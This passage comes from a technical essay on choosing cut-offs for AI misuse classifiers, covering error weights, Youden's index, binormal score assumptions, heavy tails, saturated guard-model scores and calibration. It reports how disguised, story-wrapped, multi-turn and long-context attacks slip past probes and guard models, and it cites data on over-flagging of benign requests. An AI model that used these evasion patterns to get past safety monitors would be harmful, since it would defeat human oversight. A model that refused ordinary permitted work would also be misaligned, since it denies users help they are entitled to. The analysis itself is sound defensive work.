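*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies similar factors for cyber misuse: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change each factor for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. The resulting distribution of total risk was so skewed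 that its mean lay above the middle half of the simulated outcomes. The error weight should be based on the mean, so an operator who used a typical outcome would set k too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

### Starting from a yearly total

Biological risk is usually estimated per year, not per request. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that would add 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and would also help them plan an attack. With such AI, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. This increase equates to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

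Let H be the yearly harm if the system flagged nothing, and N the number of requests a year, of which πN are harmful. The average miss then costs H/(πN), so k is H/(πNC), and the critical likelihood ratio is

$$\beta = \frac{1-\pi}{k\pi} = \frac{(1-\pi)NC}{H} \approx \frac{NC}{H}$$

The prevalence almost cancels out. If harmful requests are ten times rarer than the operator thought but the yearly harm is the same, each one does ten times as much harm on average, and the best cut-off stays where it was. If the whole $100 billion of yearly harm came through one service with 100 billion requests a year, and a false flag cost $10, β would be 10 and the best cut-off for the classifier in the running example would be 2.58.

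This shortcut works only if the estimate of yearly harm doesn't depend on a guess at the number of harmful requests. It also assumes that catching 80% of harmful requests prevents 80% of the harm. The share of harm prevented is lower if attackers rephrase and try again, and higher if an attack needs fifty answers and a few refusals are enough to stop it.

### What a false flag costs

A false flag loses the user some work, may take up a reviewer's time, and reduces trust in the company. Ten lost minutes at $30 an hour come to $5, but it is harder to put a dollar value on lost trust. *TWGuard* reports from deployment experience that false positives can substantially harm the user's experience and raise maintenance costs. A commenter on the post by Mariaccia and colleagues thought that users would notice and resent even a 99% accurate system. The commenter also suspected that when chatbots refuse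 obviously innocent requests, the cause is often a false positive from a detector for something very serious, which the company accepts because of that seriousness.

The harm from each false flag probably also rises with the number of false flags. A customer who tolerates one interruption a year may leave if interrupted every day. If so, k falls as the cut-off is lowered, and a weight that was right at a 0.1% false positive rate is too high at 5%.

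### A threshold for each action

Both parts of k depend on the response a flag triggers. Logging a request barely affects a benign user but doesn't stop a harmful request, while banning an account prevents more misuse but can seriously harm a benign user. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues describes escalating responses. A classifier rejects and logs harmful requests, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension and then a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities.

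With several actions, the operator needs a threshold for each step up the ladder. The weight for a step is the extra harm it prevents divided by the extra cost it imposes on a benign user, both compared with the step below. The dollar amounts here are invented, and the prevalence is 1 in 10,000:

| Step | Extra harm prevented | Extra cost if benign | k | Cut-off | Harmful requests affected, of 100 | Benign requests affected, per million |
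|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log for later checks | $100 | $0.01 | 10,000 | 2.00 | 98 | 22,700 |
| Use a weaker model | $500 | $0.50 | 1,000 | 2.58 | 92 | 5,000 |
| Hold for human review | $300 | $3 | 100 | 3.15 | 80 | 810 |
| Ban the account | $100 | $100 | 1 | 4.30 | 38 | 8 |

Banning everyone who scored above 3.15 would cost about $81,000 per million requests in wrongful bans and prevent $8,000 of harm. Raising the threshold to 4.30 would reduce the cost to about $840 and the harm prevented to $3,800. If a harsher action has a higher k than the next milder one, its threshold will be lower than the milder action's. The milder action is then never the best choice, and the operator should drop it and recompute the thresholds.

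In practice, a ban would normally follow several flags, not one score. By then the relevant prevalence is higher than 1 in 10,000. For example, 9% of requests that score above 3.15 are harmful.

Other systems use more than one threshold. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. US airport security sorts passengers into expedited, standard and heightened screening.

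### Reading the weight off a rule

Many developers choose a threshold without ever stating an error weight. Rearranging the definition of β recovers the weight that would make their choice optimal:

$$k = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi\beta}$$

If the rule minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates, β is the weight on the false positive rate divided by the weight on the miss rate. For a cut-off chosen some other way, β is the slope of the ROC curve at that cut-off.

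Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false flags on ordinary traffic, 2 for false flags on hard negatives and 5 for misses. Only two of their nine datasets had a validation split, one of short ordinary prompts and one of short attacks, so they effectively minimised 50 times one false positive rate plus 5 times one miss rate. This makes β equal to 10. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the implied k is 1,000.

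The weights apply to error rates, and nearly all traffic is benign, so the tenfold weight on the false positive rate does not mean that one false flag counts ten times as much as one miss. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds about 10,000 false flags in a million requests, while the same rise in the miss rate adds one miss. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the implied k would be 100. A miss and a false flag would count equally under these weights only if 1 request in 11 were an attack.

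Kramár and colleagues explain that they want almost never to flag ordinary prompts, but accept occasionally flagging hard negatives. They also cite the rarity of real attacks, which they evidently mean when they write that "true negatives" are very rare. The weight of 2 on hard negatives affected only the test scores, not the thresholds, because those datasets had no validation split. This low weight doesn't necessarily mean that a wrongly flagged security researcher matters less than another user. If there is one hard negative for every 25 ordinary requests, weights of 2 on hard negatives and 50 on ordinary requests value each false flag equally. If there is one for every 250, a false flag on a hard negative counts ten times as much as one on an ordinary request.

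An appendix gives results for an earlier weighting of 50, 2 and 1, which makes β 50 and the implied k 200. Kramár and colleagues abandoned it because it produced "extremely high false negative rates". For the probe they eventually selected, switching to the final weighting raised the rate of false flags on short ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7% and cut the rate of misses on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, that is about 600 extra false flags for each extra attack caught, so the final weighting is better only if a miss is at least as bad as about 600 false flags.

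One cannot always read a rule's implied weight from its coefficients. For an early automated search over probe designs, the same team scored each design by the largest of several weighted error rates, with a weight of 200 on ordinary false flags and 4 on misses. That ratio is also 50 to 1. But the larger of those two terms is smallest at the cut-off where they are equal. In the running example, that cut-off is about 2.82, where the likelihood ratio is 27 and the implied k is about 370, not 200.

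### Youden's index

Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed for medical tests in 1950, is the best-known rule that sets the error weight implicitly. Maximising it sets β to 1, so at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 the implied weight k is 9,999. *Hit Selection Using SSMD-Based Machine Learning Performance Metrics in High-Throughput Screening Assays* (2026) proves that this cut-off equalises the two error rates when the spreads are equal. In the running example, the cut-off is 2, which flags 2.3% of benign traffic and misses 2.3% of harmful requests.

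Youden thought that his index treated missed patients and false alarms as equally undesirable and didn't depend on how common the disease was. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that it weights the two errors equally only when half the population is ill. If 25% are ill, one missed patient counts as much as three false alarms, and if 75% are ill, the ratio is reversed. Because the cut-off stays the same as the prevalence changes, the implied weight has to change. Smits found it hard to imagine that an oncologist would value a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

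Smits accepts the index for some uses. For a rare disease it gives a sensitive test, which is reasonable if a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. The logging step in the table of actions uses the cut-off the index gives, but that cut-off would be unreasonable for banning accounts.

The index is still common in work on AI safeguards. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, use it to choose an "optimal" threshold for three classifiers of toxic text. They compare this with a "pessimistic" threshold low enough to catch every harmful example in the evaluation set, which is equivalent to an unlimited error weight. Mariaccia and colleagues base half of their benchmark score on detection and half on false positives, so a threshold tuned to that score would also have a β of 1. They also argue that in safety-critical settings a miss is much riskier than an occasional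 false flag, but the score isn't based on any particular estimate of how much riskier.

*RefusalBench* (2026) applies the index to models' refusals of biology prompts. The score fell from 0.667 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.234 for Opus 4.7, entirely because of refusals of benign requests. With the running example's k and prevalence, one percentage point of benign refusals would matter as much as 100 points of misses, so the index would greatly understate the decline.

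The case for Youden's index is stronger when the aim is to measure behaviour rather than to block or ban users. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for language models that judge other models' outputs. If one model misbehaves more often than another, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the index, so maximising the index preserves as much of the gap as possible.

### Whether costs belong in the statistics

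Al-Labadi and colleagues argue for leaving costs out, both because they are often hard to quantify and because statisticians should report what the data show separately from economic and social considerations. A user who knows the error rates can then decide whether the test is worth using. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* similarly calls the choice of which error matters more clinical, not statistical.

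This is a good reason to publish error rates at many thresholds, so that people with different values can use them, but choosing a threshold still requires a weight. The cut-off that Al-Labadi and colleagues call optimal minimises the total number of errors, which sets k to 1. In the running example that cut-off is 4.30, and it misses 62% of harmful requests. For a test still in development, Smits advises reporting the area under the ROC curve instead of choosing a cut-off. Even that may not avoid the problem, since the 2021 preprint by Al Labadi and colleagues cites an argument by Hand that the area rests on unrealistic assumptions about how bad each kind of error is.

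Scurich, John and Burns take the opposite approach in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*. They call the trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment" and want officials to state their judgment, because current procedures already contain one that other people might not accept. Their spreadsheet uses the cost ratio, the base rate and the separation to calculate a threshold for sending airline passengers to quicker screening.

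Stating the inputs also lets other people find mistakes. In one of their examples, wrongly expediting a risky passenger is three times as bad as wrongly holding back a safe one, and 25% of passengers are safe. They give β as 1, but their formula gives 3 × 0.75/0.25 = 9. β would be 1 if 75% of passengers were safe. With a separation of 2, this mistake moves the cut-off by 1.1 standard deviations and sends far too many risky passengers to the quick queue.

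### When harms vary widely

One category of misuse can include both a teenager's prank and an attack on a hospital. If the harm from a miss follows a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal) and its middle 90% spans a factor of 10,000, the mean harm is about 50 times the median. An operator who set the error weight by picturing a typical request would put the running example's cut-off almost one standard deviation too high.

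The average weight is enough only if serious and minor requests have similar scores. Otherwise, the best cut-off depends on the average weight of the harmful requests that score close to it. Suppose 1 harmful request in 100 has a weight of 9,010 and the rest have a weight of 10, so the average is still 100. If the serious attackers disguise their requests and the mean score of those requests is 3 instead of 4, the best cut-off falls only from 3.15 to 3.05. But the total weighted error more than doubles, because the classifier now misses about half of the serious requests. Changing k can't fix this, so the operator needs a classifier that detects serious requests better, probably one built for that category with its own weight.

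Tiny probabilities of catastrophic harm can dominate the estimate. Suppose each miss also carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a $10 trillion disaster. This adds $10,000 to the cost of a miss and raises k from 100 to 1,100. If the chance is one in 100 million, k is 10,100. Nobody can use evidence to distinguish between those two probabilities, yet moving from the first to the second lowers the best cut-off from 2.55 to 2.00 and raises the share of benign requests flagged from about 0.5% to 2.3%.

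Estimates of the damage are just as uncertain. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, that increase would add 1,200 expected deaths a year, a tenth of the earlier estimate of 12,000. The two estimates involve similar increases in probability, but the larger one implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

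Because the cut-off formula uses the logarithm of the error weight k, uncertainty about k has a limited effect on the cut-off. In the running example, k would have to reach about 30 million before the optimal cut-off flagged half of all benign requests. For a category where such a weight is plausible, a general-purpose classifier is probably the wrong tool, and restricting who can use the model may be better.

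### Who bears the costs

Users bear most of the harm from false flags, and the public bears most of the harm from misses. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore use a different error weight, k. If society's k were 100 and the company bore 1% of the harm from a miss and half the harm from a false flag, the company's k would be 2. Its cut-off would be 4.13, and it would detect 45% of harmful requests, compared with 80% at the cut-off that is best for society. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) placed most responsibility on AI developers and governance bodies, but saw vulnerability as spread across users and the public. The study recommends measures such as liability and mandatory insurance to make those who create the risk pay for it. Full liability would move the company's k towards society's.

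Even a weight that counts everyone's losses ignores who bears them. False flags fall mainly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as security researchers and biologists. An operator could weight their false flags more heavily, or verify these users and set a separate threshold for them. The formula gives a threshold for either choice, but it doesn't determine whether the losses are distributed fairly.

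### Working with a range

Operators can usually justify a range for k even when they can't justify a single value. Suppose each of the five inputs to k could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent. The errors partly cancel, so k is uncertain by a factor of about 12 rather than the worst-case 243. In the running example, this puts the best cut-off between about 2.5 and 3.8.

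That range is narrow enough to rule out some policies. Youden's cut-off of 2 is too low for any weight in it, and the cut-off of 4.30 that minimises total errors is too high. Within the range, the choice still matters:

| True k | Best cut-off | Cost per million at best cut-off | Cost per million at 3.15 | Cost per million with no flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.73 | 490 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
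| 100 | 3.15 | 2,790 | 2,790 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.58 | 12,700 | 20,600 | 100,000 |

If k is really 1,000, a cut-off of 3.15 gives about 60% more weighted error than the best cut-off but is still far better than using no classifier. If k is really 10, the same cut-off is no better than flagging nothing.

Scurich and colleagues found that a misplaced cut-off does more damage when the score separates the groups well. But a given error in k moves the cut-off less in that case, so the two effects roughly cancel. Starting from a β of 1, a tenfold error in k raises the loss by about 80% whether the separation is 2, 3 or 4.

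When harm is rare, the operator needs to know at least the order of magnitude of k. Smits suggests that a decision-maker needs only a qualitative view of which error is more important to avoid. But in the running example, knowing that a miss is worse than a false flag only puts the cut-off somewhere below 4.30, and the system could then flag eight benign requests in a million or tens of thousands.

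## Checking whether classifier scores are normally distributed

Even with the right error weight, the formula can give a bad cut-off if the scores don't follow the normal curves it assumes. In the running example, it predicts that 0.081% of benign requests will score above 3.15. The true share is four to six times higher if the benign scores have somewhat heavier tails, or if 1 benign request in 100 is security work that resembles an attack. Al-Labadi and colleagues, who derive the closed form for medical tests, concede that normality may seem "somewhat unrealistic" and want users to test for it first.

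### Two meanings of "binormal"

The formula requires the scores themselves, or their log-odds if the operator works with those, to be normally distributed in each class. Statisticians often use "binormal" for a weaker assumption. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment*, for example, assumes only that some increasing transformation, which need not be known, makes the scores normal in both classes.

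The weaker claim is enough for an ROC curve, because the curve depends only on how the classifier ranks requests, and an increasing transformation leaves the ranking alone. Under either claim, the curve has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{detection rate}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal scale. On the scale where both classes are normal, b is the benign standard deviation divided by the harmful one, and a is the gap between the means divided by the harmful standard deviation.

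Many classifiers produce scores that are at least roughly normally distributed. Hanley (1988), in *The Robustness of the "Binormal" Assumptions Used in Fitting ROC Curves*, found that when the true curve comes from another family, such as a power law or a pair of gamma distributions, the binormal fit differs from it too little to matter in practice, and variation between samples of cases hides the difference. That result concerns radiologists' ratings, which have only a few categories.

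*The Use of the 'Binormal' Model for Parametric ROC Analysis* (Hanley, 1996) covers tests that give a number on a continuous scale. Hanley took pairs of distributions chosen without regard to normality and transformed the scale until the healthy group was exactly normal. The diseased group then looked "remarkably Gaussian" too. Hanley criticises researchers who reject the binormal model merely because their raw data aren't normal.

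Hanley was right about ROC curves, but the evidence doesn't cover anything as accurate as a good misuse classifier. The published examples have areas under the curve of 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 0.998 in the running example. Hanley also judged the closeness to normality by eye.

### One classifier on three scales

A good binormal fit to the ROC curve doesn't justify putting raw means and standard deviations into the cut-off formula. Suppose the running example's scores are log-odds. Another operator might record the same scores as odds, by taking exponentials, or as probabilities between 0 and 1. All three versions rank requests identically and have the same ROC curve, but the formula gives three different answers:

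| Scale | Benign mean (SD) | Harmful mean (SD) | Cut-off from the formula | True best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 (1) | 4 (1) | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| Odds | 1.65 (2.16) | 90 (118) | 10.7 | 23.4 |
| Probability | 0.50 (0.21) | 0.97 (0.032) | None | 0.959 |

The cut-off of 10.7 on the odds scale corresponds to 2.37 in log-odds. It flags 0.88% of benign requests, eleven times as many as it should, and the total cost is about 9,300 per million requests, only slightly less than if nothing were flagged. On the probability scale, the likelihood ratio for normal curves with these means and spreads never exceeds about 90. Flagging is worthwhile only when the ratio is above 100, so the operator would switch off a classifier that can catch 80% of harmful requests.

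The scale also matters for real measurements. Goddard and Hinberg (1990), in *Receiver operator characteristic (ROC) curves and non-normal data*, compared kits that measure a blood marker for prostate cancer. Treating the raw readings as normal gave importantly different results from treating their logarithms as normal. The results from the logarithms agreed well with those from a method that assumes no particular distribution, and the paper advises "extreme caution" with the raw readings.

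Even if the operator transforms the scores to make them normal, setting the cut-off still requires knowing the extreme upper end of the benign distribution, which the operator was using the normal assumption to estimate. If F₀(s) is the share of benign requests that score at or below s, then Φ⁻¹(F₀(s)) is exactly normal for benign requests, whatever the distribution of raw scores. The formula applies if harmful scores are also normal on the new scale. But a cut-off of 3.15 on that scale is just the raw score that 0.081% of benign requests exceed, and the operator still has to find that score. Hanley doubted that samples of the usual size could even identify the right scale.

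### Saturated scores

The probability scale causes worse problems when nearly all of a model's scores are at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of the model's scores were at zero or one. Holding the false positive rate to 1% cut the model's recall (its detection rate) to about a tenth of its original level.

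No threshold can separate requests with the same score. Suppose 85% of harmful requests and 3% of benign ones score exactly one. An operator who tolerates at most 1% false flags can flag only a third of these tied requests, chosen at random, which catches 28% of the harmful ones. With the running example's costs, flagging a request is worthwhile only if its likelihood ratio is above 100. A tied request's ratio is 85/3, or about 28, so the best policy is to flag nothing. If ties caused Na's guard to lose recall, about 10% of the benign cases must have had the top score.

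This probably happens because the reasoning has already reached a conclusion before the model writes its verdict, so the verdict's probability reflects little more than whether the verdict matches the reasoning. Averaging the verdicts from several chains of reasoning would probably not restore a useful score, because drawing a new chain changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text. Na tested one reasoning guard and compared it with ResponseGuard, which Na designed. ResponseGuard scores text in a single pass, and its scores spread across the whole range.

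Sampling can produce ties as well. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) used a language model's tendency to refuse to detect harmful prompts. One early version generated 100 responses to each prompt and used the share of refusals as the score. On a small set of 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts, it caught half of the toxic ones at a false positive rate of 10% and none at 1%. Hu and colleagues believe that the model refused some benign prompts all 100 times, so no threshold could exclude those prompts and still catch toxic ones. Their final detector avoids this problem by using the model's raw outputs for the first word of its response.

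Some ties may come from rounding alone. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly one. Operators can avoid this by storing the difference between the two raw outputs, $z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$, which equals the log-odds. This doesn't help if the extreme scores come from the model itself rather than from rounding. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) reports that many commercial services return only a decision, so their customers can measure the two error rates at the vendor's threshold but have no score distribution to examine.

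### Scores that are the highest of many

Instead of averaging its token scores, a probe can take the highest. This is attractive, since a short harmful passage then counts fully however much innocent text surrounds it. But a longer text gives harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident. If the token scores in a benign text are independent and standard normal, the chance that the highest of n exceeds c is

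$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi(c)^n$$

| Tokens in the text | Benign texts flagged at a threshold of 4 | Threshold for an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 4.75 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 5.20 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 5.61 |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 6.00 |

The highest of many normally distributed token scores isn't normally distributed. Its distribution has a longer upper tail, and its centre rises with the number of tokens, so the highest scores in traffic of mixed lengths don't follow a single normal curve, even if every token score is normal.

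Kramár and colleagues saw this happen with their Gemini probes. One design adds up the highest token score from each of 20 scoring heads. With a threshold chosen on short prompts, it flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones. The long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, were the same kind of coding queries with the contents of software repositories added, so the users' requests were no more suspicious.

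The independent-token model exaggerates the effect, because neighbouring tokens have similar scores. The probe's design also makes a large difference. The team selected a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, and its false positive rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%. Cunningham and colleagues take the highest value of a running average that gives half the weight to each new token and half to everything before it. When Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe with a running average, its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 13.6%.

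Averaging over the whole text removes the problem with length but can hide a few harmful tokens in a long prompt. The team's plain averaging probe flagged only 0.5% of long benign prompts, but it missed 99% of long attacks, compared with 14% of short ones. If 100 harmful tokens each score 4 points higher than usual, they raise the average of a 900,000-token prompt by 0.0004, which is less than the normal variation of about 0.001 in the average of that many independent scores. Averages of many tokens also tend towards a normal distribution, so an averaging probe might pass every test of normality and still miss nearly all long attacks.

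Scoring one conversation repeatedly creates the same risk as scoring a long text, because every extra check is another chance for a false flag. Na's ResponseGuard can score an answer again after each sentence and stop it as soon as the score crosses a threshold. At a threshold of one half, it interrupted 28.5% of benign answers, though a single check of the finished answer would also have flagged some of those.

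### Mixed traffic

Benign traffic includes recipes, homework, code and penetration testing, and there is no reason to expect a classifier to score them all alike. The nine datasets that Kramár and colleagues used show how much the error rates can differ. The rates below come from the selected probe, the plain averaging probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify each request.

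| Dataset | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign requests flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 11.5% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
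| Multi-turn attacks | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The short hard negatives include questions about past security breaches and requests to check code for weaknesses. The selected probe flagged them almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts, and the language model's ratio was even higher. For the attacks rewritten as stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro embedded requests in a narrative. Some of these datasets are small. Every rate for multi-turn hard negatives is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 such conversations. If so, the true rate behind the 11.5% could be from about 6% to 22%.

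If we assume that each group's scores are normal with the same spread, these rates put ordinary prompts and short attacks 3.8 standard deviations apart for the selected probe, close to the running example's 4. Short hard negatives and attacks rewritten as stories are only 1.7 apart. The separation for a tool used solely by security professionals might be nearer 1.7, where the best cut-off with β at 100 would catch about 3% of attacks.

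Most services have some of each kind of traffic. Suppose that 1% of benign requests in the running example are hard negatives with a mean score of 2.5. A cut-off of 3.15 flags 26% of them, and the overall false positive rate becomes

$$0.99 \times 0.081\% + 0.01 \times 25.7\% = 0.34\%$$

Three-quarters of the false flags now come from 1% of the users' requests. Fitting a single normal curve to all the benign scores hardly helps, because the hard negatives barely affect the mean (0.025) or the standard deviation (1.03). The fitted curve predicts a false-flag rate of 0.12%. Moving to the best cut-off for the true mixture, 3.47, lowers the total cost per million from 5,400 to 4,900, still well above the 2,790 without hard negatives.

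Guard models vary widely in how they handle harmless prompts with alarming words. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested them on prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". The smaller Granite Guardian model correctly passed only 28% of these prompts, compared with 77% for WildGuard and 95% for Llama Guard 3. WildGuard was among the best at telling safe from unsafe prompts on the other benchmarks, so an operator who looked only at those benchmarks would have little warning of a second hump in the benign scores.

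The scores of harmful requests are also a mixture. Hanley suggested that diseased patients' test results vary more than healthy people's partly because a disease has several subtypes. Disguised attacks form the lower part of the harmful distribution, and their share can grow when attackers learn what gets through.

### Heavy tails and rare harm

Scores can also depart from normality without any visible second group. Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, looks much like a normal curve in the middle, but extreme values are more common. If benign scores in the running example followed it, the cut-off of 3.15 would flag 0.48% of benign requests. How much this matters depends on where the cut-off is:

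| Critical likelihood ratio (β) | Cut-off from the formula | FPR if benign scores are normal | FPR with heavier tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 3.15 | 0.081% | 0.48% |
| 10,000 | 4.30 | 0.0008% | 0.13% |

The two distributions give practically the same answer at a β of 1, but at a β of 10,000 the normal curve is wrong by a factor of about 150. Rare harm raises β and moves the cut-off into the upper tail of the benign distribution, where the operator has the least data. In a sample of 1,000 benign scores, fewer than one on average would be above 3.15. The fitted mean and standard deviation therefore come almost entirely from scores below that point, and the curve above it depends on the assumption that the scores are normally distributed.

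The reassuring results from medicine therefore don't carry over to misuse classifiers. Hajian-Tilaki, Hanley and colleagues (1997) simulated skewed and two-humped scores and fitted binormal curves to their ranks in *A Comparison of Parametric and Nonparametric Approaches to ROC Analysis*. In the worst case, the average estimate of the area under the curve was off by only 0.023. But two curves can have nearly the same area and very different slopes at the far left end, where a misuse classifier's best cut-off lies.

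Walsh (1997), in *Limitations to the Robustness of Binormal ROC Curves*, found small biases even in the estimated area under the ROC curve when binormal curves were fitted to data from a logistic model, which is similar but has slightly heavier tails. The biases grew when the observed thresholds covered a narrower part of the curve, and they distorted statistical tests that compared two classifiers. Estimating a classifier's performance at an extreme threshold from data at a few ordinary ones is harder still.

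### How published classifiers behave in the tail

The straight-line form of the binormal curve allows a test of classifiers whose owners have published only error rates. Two points on the ROC curve determine a and b, and the line then predicts a third point. Hu and colleagues report detection rates at false positive rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1% for their own detector, MULI, and for OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard. They used two collections of real chatbot prompts. In the table, the rates at 10% and 1% predict the one at 0.1%:

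| Classifier | Prompts | Predicted detection rate | Observed detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 69% | 67% |
| OpenAI moderation | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 51% | 64% |
| Llama Guard | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 38% | 7% |
| MULI | ToxicChat | 49% | 43% |
| OpenAI moderation | ToxicChat | 10% | 6% |
| Llama Guard | ToxicChat | 16% | 5% |

MULI comes close to the binormal prediction on both collections. The moderation service does better than predicted on one and worse on the other. Each collection has about 5,000 benign test prompts, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means about five prompts, and chance could explain most of these gaps. Chance can't easily explain Llama Guard's shortfall on LMSYS-Chat-1M. With five false flags, the true false positive rate might be as low as 0.03%, but the binormal line predicts a detection rate of 25% even at that rate. A small number of benign prompts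 seem to have scored higher than nearly all the toxic ones.

Since this test uses only the ROC curve, a good result supports just the weaker claim that both classes are normal on the same scale, for some choice of scale. Hu and colleagues also publish histograms of the three detectors' log-odds on ToxicChat. Most benign prompts score below 3 on MULI and most toxic ones above 0, but the highest benign score is 7.9. The three highest-scoring benign prompts are all requests for sexual or suggestive text, such as "Tell me something risque". People could reasonably disagree about whether such prompts are toxic, so part of a heavy tail may come from disputed labels. Kramár and colleagues also suspect labelling errors in their data.

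Small technical changes can reduce detection in the tail much more than in the rest of the curve. When Hu and colleagues based MULI on a version of the same Llama 2 model with weights stored at lower precision, the detection rate fell from 98% to 93% at a 10% false positive rate, and from 44% to 18% at a 0.1% false positive rate.

The assumption looks reasonable for some medical tests. Hajian-Tilaki and colleagues cite blood tests for liver function in which healthy people's results were approximately normal and only the patients' results were skewed. When harm is rare, this is better for choosing a cut-off than the reverse, because the benign distribution matters more. It is often hard to tell how common such cases are. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* states that most papers using the standard software for comparing radiologists do not report how their confidence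 scores were distributed. In that study's own data, the scores bunched at the extremes.

### Calibrated scores

Developers sometimes cite good calibration as evidence that a score is suitable for setting thresholds. In a calibrated classifier, for example, 70% of the requests given a 70% chance of being harmful are harmful. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. ResponseGuard's error was 4.3 percentage points. Na reduced it to 1.5 through temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant. This changes neither the ranking of requests nor the shape of the log-odds distribution.

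Lek and colleagues compared a range of guards in the same way. Their own, LLaDA-Guard, classifies text by whether a "safe" or an "unsafe" label better explains it. Its average error was 8.8 points, compared with 13.8 for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard ranked prompts slightly better but made more mistakes with over 90% confidence. When the researchers revealed prompts a little at a time, several guards' scores jumped from low to near certainty at a single alarming phrase. Such jumps are likely to put some harmless requests far out in the benign tail.

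Average calibration error is a poor guide to calibration near an extreme cut-off. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, a likelihood ratio of 100 corresponds to a calibrated probability of about 99%, while a probability of 98% corresponds to a ratio of only 49. An error of one percentage point here therefore roughly halves the likelihood ratio, and a classifier whose error averages 1.5 points over all predictions could easily have an error that large near the cut-off.

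Calibration does give a useful check on normality, though. Let ℓ be the log-odds from a calibrated classifier, after subtracting the log-odds of harm in the data used for calibration. Then ℓ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the two densities must satisfy

$$f_1(\ell) = e^{\ell} f_0(\ell)$$

If benign values are normal with mean m and variance v, the right-hand side integrates to $e^{m+v/2}$. A density must integrate to 1, so m must be −v/2. The harmful values are then also normal, with mean +v/2 and the same variance, so the gap between the two means must equal the variance. The running example meets this condition once we convert its scores to log-likelihood ratios, 4(s − 2), which have means of −8 and 8 and a variance of 16. If a guard's log-odds have unequal variances in the two classes, or a gap between means that doesn't equal the variance, they can't be both calibrated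 and normal.

### Checks to run

A standard significance test for normality isn't much help because its result depends heavily on the sample size. When Hajian-Tilaki and colleagues applied one to strongly skewed simulated data, it rejected normality in 67% of samples of 40 and 97% of samples of 100. For moderately skewed data, the figures were 34% and 59%. The test can therefore miss severe skew in a small sample, while with a million scores it would reject normality for almost any classifier, perhaps because of a departure too small to affect the cut-off. Hanley preferred to judge the size of the departure.

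A quantile plot shows how far the scores depart from a normal distribution and where on the scale they do so. The operator sorts n scores from lowest to highest and plots the i-th one against Φ⁻¹((i − 0.5)/n). Normally distributed scores fall on a straight line whose slope is their standard deviation. If the points at the upper right bend upwards, the upper tail is heavier than normal. A flat run at the top means scores are tied at a ceiling, and a sudden step near the end usually means there is a second group of requests. The scores should be log-odds, because even the well-behaved classifier in the running example would look far from normal if its scores were plotted as probabilities.

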